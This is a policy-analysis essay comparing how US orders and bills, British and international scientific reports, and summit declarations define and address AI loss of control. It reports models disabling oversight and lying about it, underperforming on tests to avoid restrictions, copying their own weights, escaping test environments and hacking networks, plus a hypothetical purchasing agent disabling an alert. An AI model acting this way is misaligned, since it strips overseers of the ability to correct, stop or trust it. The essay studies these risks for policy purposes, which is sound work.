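President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated the ability to escape control as one of several dangerous capabilities. It applied to powerful models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples of how they might do so. Two were forms of misuse: helping people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third was the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

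The order described deception as a way for a model to escape human control, but deception does not explain why a model would try to escape. In keeping with its list of capabilities, the order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, security and adversarial test results. A model able to deceive its overseers might also deceive its testers, however, so a clean test result would have been least reliable as evidence about deception. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

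The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closer to a diagnosis. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and so hard to rely on in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It recommends research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. These recommendations fit the problem the plan describes, but that problem is a tool the armed forces cannot trust rather than a system that escapes. Interpretability research could still help with several causes of losing control, because it might reveal a wrong goal or a hidden plan before the model acted on it. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report for the State Department, has a fuller theory of how control could fail, but it is advice to the government rather than government policy.

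Federal officials changed their position on AI in 2026 because of one model's abilities. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise attributes the executive order of June 2026 to Mythos's cyber abilities.

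Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created a voluntary framework under which developers work with federal agencies on national-security assessments, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order addresses capabilities that would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a foreign government. Early access could also help officials find a model that resists control, but only if they test for that as well as for hacking skill.

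Mills reports that ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Weak guardrails are chiefly a misuse problem, because they let people make a model do what its developer forbids. The Center for American Progress argues that the supposedly voluntary framework now amounts to licensing.

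In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, a group of senators called this approach ad hoc and unpredictable, and warned that it would push customers towards Chinese models with downloadable weights. They also cited OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment in July and broken into another organisation's network "without any instructions to take those actions". The incident they described was a loss of control, whereas the administration had acted on a danger that depends on who obtains a model.

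President Trump's statements are harder to reconcile with a concern about losing control. On 14 September 2026, according to Solender, he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord's title need not reflect a fear of machines that surpass people.

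By December, six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the 31st, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). None of these measures depends on a particular cause of loss of control. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules for testing and access, but someone would still have to decide which failures those rules should prevent. The minimum standards may show which failures the administration has in mind. Until they are published, the accord is better evidence that the administration wants companies to look responsible for their models than that it expects any model to escape.

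### Three bills in December 2026

Congress had three major proposals before it by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that they share the same basic design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

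| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Government safety standards, which also cover internal use |
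| Direct limit on AI that improves AI | No | No | Yes |

The definition of a critical safety incident changed as legislators copied it. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026 that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with the state laws, dropped both the requirement of actual harm and the item on deception. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte turned part of that draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The July bill reuses most of California's wording, including "evading control", and restores the item on deception. But it lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without mentioning death or injury. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, confirms this.

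The July bill improves on California's version by dropping the injury requirement, so a developer would have to report a failure while there was still time to learn from it. The model that ignored commands for a week would count. However, the July bill does not define loss of control either. The injury requirement settled most doubtful cases. Without it, the duty to report depends on the undefined phrase, and companies could reasonably disagree about whether one ignored command is an incident. A modest fix would be to require a report whenever a model continues after an authorised person has tried to stop it.

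The July bill's list of what a company's safety framework must contain closely follows California's, but it also omits a useful item on models that get around oversight inside the company. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted new wording on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By December, Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* had described the July version as overriding new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

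Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. But Schiff's reasons differ from the administration's. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he pointed to developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Most definitions of loss of control leave out collusion between agents. Testing a single model may miss a danger that arises when hundreds of copies exchange messages. Approval before release would help prevent collusion only if the verification organisations tested groups of agents.

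The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are also responding to recent AI behaviour. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. The Act would therefore place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally, which is the stage at which those models broke out. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would come too late in such a case unless its monitors were already watching the tests.

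### Remedies without a diagnosis

Apart from the 2025 Action Plan, American texts mostly describe loss of control as a behaviour or a capability and don't specify its cause. This makes enforcement easier, because an inspector can check whether a model ignored a command but would struggle to establish why. Like the European code's broad definition, this approach also covers models that go wrong in ways nobody listed.

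The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Defying such an order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Companies would have to report sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a capability that a model concealed from monitoring, or a loss-of-control scenario, even if nobody was hurt.

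The switch would work whatever the model's motive, as long as the model still ran on computers its developer controlled. The hospitals could not stop their purchasing agent outright without stopping deliveries too, but they could use the throttling option to slow it down while staff relearned how to place orders. Throttling is therefore one of the few measures in these bills that would help with passive loss of control, though its sponsors present it as protection against catastrophe.

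An open cause does more damage when a law asks somebody to estimate risk. Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill calls the level acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how probable and how large each is. In simplified form, a model passes if

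*B* > *p* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. Suppose the expected benefit is $2 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The model then passes if *p* is below 2 per cent.

Two assessors could look at the same clean test results and disagree about *p*. One thinks any loss of control would come from a badly specified goal, which varied tests usually expose, and puts *p* at 0.5 per cent. The other thinks a power-seeking model would behave well until it was free to act, so the tests barely change an earlier estimate of 5 per cent. The model would pass only with the first assessor. The bill doesn't specify a cause, but assessors have to assume one to estimate *p*, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the more optimistic assessor. Regulators could limit this by making assessors state which causes they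 considered and what evidence would have changed their estimate.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the purchasing agent broke into a supplier's database to learn its lowest prices, the supplier could have a claim against the developer. A developer who expects to pay has a reason to find out whether the fault lay in the score, the training or the permissions, and to correct it. But the rule is weakest for the largest disasters, because the compensation owed could exceed what any company owns.

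The same bill contains the clearest exception to the American pattern. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers make sense only if AI can improve faster than people can supervise it, so they imply a cause of loss of control even if the quoted text does not state one. TC260 described the same danger in September 2026 and called for attention and vigilance, whereas the American bill would let officials slow the process down.

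Such a limit needs to take effect in time and use a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but during those 18 months he or she might have to rely on the company to report problems.

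## Scientific assessments written for governments

Scientific assessments written for governments try to explain why an AI system would escape control, which most American bills leave open. These assessments are not binding, so they can discuss mechanisms that no inspector could yet check. Since 2023 they have described two ways people could lose control: AI systems could undermine it, or people could gradually stop exercising it. Researchers have studied the first much more closely, and most of the remedies they propose are meant to prevent it.

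### Britain's discussion paper of 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, background reading for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, described both routes. The government notes on its web page that the paper does not represent government policy.

The paper begins its account of people handing over decisions with ordinary software. Recommendation algorithms have increased the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms have misdiagnosed patients. Organisations keep using such systems because they are cheaper than people or work at least as well overall. As production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control costs more. The paper compares this to climate change, a problem that many people recognise but still find hard to stop. This account assumes that the AI is misaligned from the start, whereas in the theory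 of gradual disempowerment every system may follow its instructions.

According to the paper, a system could reduce human control by its own actions only if it were disposed to do so and capable enough to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, such as a terrorist or someone who regards AI as humanity's natural successor, who might give the system the goal of preserving itself. It could also come from an unintended goal, since many such goals would be easier to achieve with less human control. This second route combines two of the four causes. People would want to stop the system because its goal was unintended, and power-seeking would lead it to resist them.

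The paper found early signs of the necessary capabilities in manipulation, hacking and self-replication. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side. They agreed with that side considerably more often afterwards. The paper judged that no system at the time was capable enough to pose a significant risk, and noted that many experts thought the danger very unlikely.

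It calls in general terms for more research, a shared understanding of the risks and continued international work on safety. It also warns that companies may lack the economic incentive to build sufficient guardrails. If competition makes people hand over decisions to AI, research alone will not stop them, but the paper proposes no way to change the incentives.

### Active and passive loss of control

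The governments at Bletchley also started the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An independent team writes the report and makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who give only technical feedback. The 2026 edition lists China, the European Union and Britain among the nominating bodies, but not the United States.

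The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. People lose control passively when they delegate decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or when they trust a system so much that they stop checking it. Loss of control is active when the system undermines control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. The hospitals lost control of their purchasing agent in both ways, because the agent disabled an alert and the finance office had stopped reading its orders.

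A later House of Lords Library briefing for British parliamentarians uses the same terms. It says that experts disagree about when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk.

The report further divides active loss of control by whether someone intended it. One person with a sufficiently capable system could tell it to resist all interference and ignore any later instruction, including that person's own. The 2025 edition found little work on safeguards against this. In an update that November, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. Training a model to refuse such a request would therefore be weak protection against someone determined to make it.

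Most of the 2025 chapter is about unintended active loss of control, because researchers have given it the most attention. Researchers' attention is a reasonable basis for choosing what to summarise, but it doesn't show that passive loss of control is less likely or less serious.

### What a system would need

The 2025 edition lists ten capabilities that could, in some combination, let a system undermine control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a shorter selection of seven. A system might need to:

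- plan and act on its own over long periods;
- create false beliefs in people;
- infer what people believe and want;
- use information about itself and its situation;
- get around monitoring;
- persuade people to act;
- copy itself and adapt to new circumstances.

Both editions define these capabilities by what a system does, and state that the definitions assume nothing about consciousness. In the Chinese framework, *ziwo yishi* may refer to a system's ability to use information about itself. Advisers nominated by China gave feedback on the 2026 edition, which was published five months after TC260 used "self-awareness" in a heading. Chinese officials have had access to a detailed explanation of lost control that does not require a machine to be conscious, though the advisers' participation does not mean that Beijing accepts it.

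A system may have a capability and never use it, so the 2025 edition also covers what would lead a system to do so. The 2026 edition adds the deployment environment, especially how critical the surrounding processes are, what the system can access, and what it has permission to do. The purchasing agent had access to email and the alert settings, and permission to sign contracts, in a place where a missing part could kill a patient. The 2026 edition therefore suggests that policymakers consider rules on access and permissions, but notes that restricting AI in critical settings would also reduce its benefits.

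### Why a system would use its capabilities

Both editions give goal misspecification as a cause of misalignment, and the 2025 edition shows how it can arise even when everyone agrees on the goal. In one experiment, people with limited time rated summaries written by an AI system, and the system learned from their ratings. Because the raters' approval was a poor proxy for accuracy, the summaries became more convincing but less accurate. Some contained invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

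The raters needed a better way to check the summaries. A clearer description of the task would not have corrected the problem, because they already knew what a good summary was. One response is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The 2025 edition cites evidence that such help can make people's feedback faster or more accurate. This approach works only if the assisting system does not share the fault it is supposed to find.

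It is uncertain whether more capable systems will make the problem worse. They might, because harder tasks are harder to judge and more capable systems find more loopholes. But by 2025, human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive replies. According to the 2026 report, it is still unclear whether existing research will be enough as systems improve.

Both editions also list goal misgeneralisation as a cause. The 2025 edition illustrates one version with a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off the sofa only when the owner is home. Similarly, an AI system that can tell when people are watching might learn to behave well only then, and would look well behaved in every test. The 2025 edition reported little evidence that misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI at the time.

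The 2025 edition also discusses mathematical predictions of power-seeking and gives two reasons to treat them with caution. Some of the models assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, which is false. They also rely on the idea of a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in a general-purpose model. These objections weaken the predictions but don't show that power-seeking is unlikely. The 2026 chapter relies on experiments instead.

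### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible"

The 2025 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 chapter, regaining control must instead be "either extremely costly or impossible". The executive summary of the 2026 edition keeps the older wording, which suggests that the writers did not consider the change major.

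The two versions can nevertheless give different answers. Suppose that every hospital in a country relies on AI purchasing agents and nobody can order supplies by hand. Officials know they could regain control by switching off the agents and rebuilding the purchasing departments, but patients would go without supplies for months. The path is clear but extremely costly, so this case fits the 2026 wording better. Now suppose that a program escapes on Monday, nobody knows how to stop it, and a cheap software patch removes it on Wednesday. This case fits the other wording better, because there was no clear path to regaining control on Monday, but doing so was never extremely costly.

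The older test depends on what people know at the time, so it is easier to apply in an emergency. The newer test requires an estimate of the eventual cost of regaining control. It fits passive loss of control better, because people in that situation often know how to take back a task, but doing so would be too costly. However, a footnote in the 2026 edition limits the chapter to active loss of control and refers readers to a later chapter on human autonomy, which only partly covers similar scenarios.

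### The evidence in the 2026 edition

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server.

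These results show that models can take individual steps towards escaping control under favourable conditions. To escape in the sense of the 2026 definition, they would have to combine many steps over a long period while people tried to stop them. The assessment found that AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and it concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control.

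The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described behaviour that undermines control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", but judged current AI capabilities insufficient for a full loss of control.

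Experts disagree more about the future than about these experiments. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2025 edition adds that a loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary virus cannot make new plans when people try to remove it.

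The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait may be unprepared. The 2025 edition warns that if AI progresses extremely rapidly and systems often hide their misalignment, waiting until the risk is clear might leave too little time.

The research directions in the 2026 edition mostly follow from the causes it identifies. Varied training environments should reduce misgeneralisation, and scalable oversight should improve feedback. The report also lists interpretability research. Developers can monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or supervise agents with AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. They can also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to subvert its controls. The report warns that penalties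 can teach a model to hide the penalised behaviour, as others have warned about power-seeking.

### How much capability a loss of control requires

The Gladstone Action Plan, which the US State Department commissioned and received in 2024, makes extreme capability part of its definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues quote it as describing a future system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This definition explains how a system could escape control but not why it would try. It also excludes the purchasing agent, which any competent technician could unplug, and every case in which people simply stop supervising.

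A definition of this kind favours early measures. If no human effort can contain the system once it exists, an emergency stop comes too late, so governments have to limit what developers build or how quickly they build it. The American SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth fits that reasoning. The definition's weakness is that officials who looked only for an uncontainable system could overlook the smaller failures that might warn them of one.

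The Singapore Consensus began in 2025 as a research agenda to complement the International AI Safety Report. It first defined loss of control as "advanced AI systems such as AGI" escaping human control with no clear path to regaining it, a definition Stix and colleagues also quote. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. The 2026 edition, published five months after the International AI Safety Report changed its wording, drops AGI from the definition but keeps "no clear path". More than 100 people contributed to the new edition in a personal capacity, including Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

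The Singapore scientists separate autonomy, generality and intelligence, whereas the Gladstone definition uses a single measure of capability. A robotic lawnmower has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. Systems that combine all three are the hardest to control, so developers can make a system safer by limiting any one of them. They can confine an agent to a sandbox, remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject, or use a less intelligent model for a simple job. The purchasing agent needs some autonomy to place orders, but it doesn't need to know how to break into a supplier's database. Removing knowledge is unreliable, however, because further training can often restore it.

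The 2025 edition grouped its research priorities under risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. For loss of control, its priorities include:

- tests that remain valid when a model recognises them;
- secure access for independent evaluators;
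- clear red lines for control-undermining capabilities;
- ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI;
- written reasoning that stays honest and readable;
- ways for outside authorities to learn how companies use advanced AI internally.

Verifying that AI supervisors work properly matters for both kinds of lost control. Developers increasingly use AI to carry out their own safety checks, and the Singapore scientists warn that staff may struggle to understand the resulting system of oversight. An AI supervisor might conceal a problem, or it might work well while the people responsible for it can no longer tell.

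The 2026 edition also describes how people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, which could lead to a loss of control without a system resisting human control or people slowly handing it over. Some agents already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, and the Singapore scientists fear that such systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Correcting a badly specified goal would not help if the person who released the agent wanted it to survive by itself. The 2026 edition proposes preparing guardrails and security measures for the networks where such agents operate.

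### What Britain's AI Security Institute tests

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. One area of its research agenda is autonomous systems, which the institute describes as covering misuse that escalates out of control and harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". This description applies whatever the system's motive. Two other areas cover the manipulation of people and the effects of widespread AI on economic and social structures.

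One of its tests divides self-replication into smaller tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both since surpassed, which did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly on other tasks. The test shows which obstacles still stop a model, but not whether the model could complete all the steps in order against resistance, or whether it would try without instructions.

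According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the AI Security Institute tests systems before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. It also funds research through the Alignment Project. Its findings are advisory, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the Trends Report is not intended to recommend policy.

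In May 2026 the AI Security Institute considered whether people will still be able to see what AI systems are doing. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-governmental organisations. It examines how systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor during use and investigate after an incident. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that oversight will determine how far people can trust systems that work on long tasks by themselves.

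Studying oversight usefully complements tests of self-replication because oversight can fail for different reasons. An agent might hide its actions, or it might record them honestly in a log so long that nobody reads it. Investigators would need to establish which had happened, since better detection of deception would not help if the problem was an unread log.

### Remedies for passive loss of control

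The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts its remedies for over-reliance on AI in the chapter on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. One clinical study cited there found that three months after clinics introduced AI, their doctors were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

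The report suggests making people more accountable for their decisions, designing tasks that keep them mentally engaged, and teaching them to use AI well. It also mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether their staff depend too heavily on AI. The hospitals could add an obviously bad order to the agent's proposals and see whether anyone rejected it, or have staff place a week's orders by hand. Repeating such drills over several years would reveal a slow loss of skill, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act may miss because it focuses on individual decisions.

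The main obstacle is that people delegate work to save time, and making them do it without AI gives up some of that benefit. The hospitals would have to treat drills as a cost of safety, as they do with fire drills, and a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to stop holding them.

These remedies apply to individuals and organisations. The report acknowledges that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, but it calls the wider effects on society highly speculative. Its labour chapter warns that income may shift from workers to the owners of capital, and mentions slower deployment as one way to give workers time to adapt. The report presents these as separate risks, but gradual disempowerment would connect them, since people who lose both skills and bargaining power find it harder to take decisions back from AI.

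| Text | Proposed for AI that undermines control | Proposed for people who stop exercising control |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Research, a shared understanding of the risks and international work | The same general proposals |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Independent evaluation, more experiments and analysis of threats | More study |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Better training and feedback, monitoring, possible rules on access and permissions | Reliance drills, accountability and AI literacy, under human autonomy |
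| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Stronger tests, red lines and verified AI supervisors | Research on gradual disempowerment and discussion of how to keep control of institutions |

Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their work on loss of control because of its "uncertain nature". They plot scenarios by severity and by how hard they would be to stop, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. They distinguish minor deviations, "bounded" losses of control that people could contain at great cost, and "strict" ones that end in extinction. Disempowerment fits this method badly because an economy could grow while most people lost their influence over it, so a measure of economic damage might show no harm.

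The exclusion is reasonable in a study that offers officials measures they can use immediately, but it doesn't justify a government ignoring the problem. The International AI Safety Report describes the likelihood, nature and timing of active loss of control as unusually ambiguous too, and still gives it a chapter. Parts of passive loss of control can also be measured, as the study of tumour detection shows. A health ministry could record how well staff work without AI and how long a hospital could operate if its systems stopped, even if nobody can predict how dependence will eventually affect society.

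*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 definition and separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately resists, from accidental ones, which arise from the way people and systems interact. It classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, along with agents that act too quickly for people to intervene. For all accidental incidents, it proposes circuit breakers modelled on the automatic halts used by stock exchanges and nuclear reactors. These would range from a switch in one organisation to a coordinated international shutdown.

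A circuit breaker suits fast-moving agents because a pause breaks the chain of reactions between them, but it is much less suited to slow dependence. The hospitals came to rely on their purchasing agent gradually, over many orders, so there is no obvious moment for the breaker to trip, and halting the agent would stop the deliveries.

Gruetzemacher's proposals for resilience are more useful here. They include more secure supplies of food and medicine and backup sources of power, so that authorities could shut down infrastructure without causing a second disaster. Officials are also more likely to order a shutdown if they expect society to withstand it. The hospitals would need a reserve of ventilator parts, a second supplier and a few employees who still place orders by hand. If regaining control is hard mainly because of the harm and disruption it would cause, these preparations would help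 by reducing both.

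## Summit declarations and other national guidelines

Summit declarations explain dangers more briefly than scientific reports to governments because every delegation has to accept the wording. Three international texts from 2023 and 2024 deal with AI escaping control. In autumn 2023, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct that same autumn as voluntary guidance for companies. In May 2024, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

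| Text | Operative phrase | Implied cause | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Misalignment, and capabilities nobody fully understands | Safety tests, and openness about plans to limit harmful capabilities |
| Hiroshima | Models "making copies of themselves" | None | Tests in secure environments, protection of model weights |
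| Seoul | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Misuse or misalignment | Safeguards such as human oversight, shared risk thresholds |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration says that problems of control arise partly because people do not fully understand what the most capable models can do, and so cannot easily predict it. The AI Act reuses the declaration's wording on control but leaves out this explanation. The declaration gives the same explanation for deliberate misuse. Poor understanding explains why people are caught off guard, but not why a system would act against their wishes. The hospitals' managers did not foresee that their purchasing agent would renew an exclusive contract, but the agent did so because of how the finance office scored it.

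Testing is a sensible remedy if the problem is ignorance, and the signatories gave developers of powerful models a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing. They did not specify what should happen when a test reveals a misaligned model. Each country could choose policies to suit its circumstances.

The delegations may have had no more precise wording to use, because researchers had not yet fully defined alignment. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, one expert wrote that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined".

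The G7 code of conduct asks companies to pay attention to models that copy themselves or train other models, but it doesn't explain why a model would do either. Training other models is also normal practice, since developers often use one model to produce training material for another. It becomes a problem of control when nobody has approved it or nobody can follow what the first model passes on, but the code doesn't mention this condition.

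The G7 code's countermeasures would help against self-copying, even though the code does not explain what would cause it. Under the code, companies should test models in secure environments at several stages, especially before release, which should keep any copy a model makes during a test from spreading. They should also store model weights securely and limit who can access them. These measures are aimed at theft and leaks, but they would also hinder a model that tried to send its own weights elsewhere. The code is less useful after a model has made such an attempt. It encourages companies to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards", but in the OECD principles on which the code builds, "AI actors" means people and organisations, not models.

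The Seoul Ministerial Statement goes further by listing ways a model might evade human oversight: getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. It also distinguishes a model's "capability" to evade oversight from its "propensity" to do so, as the European code later did. The word "explicit" matters for agents. If the hospitals had told their purchasing agent to use whatever tools it needed, and it had started a second copy of itself to negotiate overnight, it would have been acting under a general permission to use tools, without explicit approval to copy itself.

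The ministers' remedy is partly circular, because they wanted to stop models from evading human oversight with safeguards such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight. That helps only if the new oversight is harder to evade than the oversight the model has already escaped, for instance because the records of the model's actions are kept on a system it cannot edit.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Ministers hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. Testers can apply a capability threshold without knowing why a model would act, for example by checking whether it can copy itself to a rented server. A threshold for propensity is harder because testers would need some idea of why a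 model would evade oversight to decide which situations might lead it to do so.

China backed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27 countries that signed in Seoul alongside the EU, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The subject of loss of control is unlikely to have been the reason, since four months later China's TC260 standards committee published its own warning about AI that copies itself and tries to seize control.

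### Where the subject disappears

The Paris summit in February 2025 did not produce the shared thresholds. Its main statement focused on access to AI, jobs and sustainability, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. As Dawn reported in *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), they made no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public. A robust system keeps working under stress or attack. An agent that resists shutdown would be robust in that sense, so the word gives little guidance on control.

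Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 officials updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima code in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online, and their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Incident sharing could cover a model's escape if governments agree to count it as an incident.

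In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its agenda listed "robust human oversight" under human rights, next to transparency and accountability. In that setting, oversight mainly protects people subject to an AI system's decisions, such as someone refused a benefit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. The recurring themes it lists are divides between countries, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation, and do not include loss of control.

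The consultations before the meeting suggest why. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Few countries have companies that build the most advanced models, and many governments depend on foreign suppliers. These governments can lose control in a more immediate way, when a supplier changes a model's safeguards or withdraws the model. Local engineers and computing power are a remedy for a health ministry in that position, but they would not make the models more likely to follow instructions.

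### The UN's scientific panel names a cause

The UN process also produced the most specific account of the cause from any of these forums, though governments did not negotiate it. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and China and Russia voted in favour. According to SpaceDaily, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its findings do not represent the views of the UN or any government.

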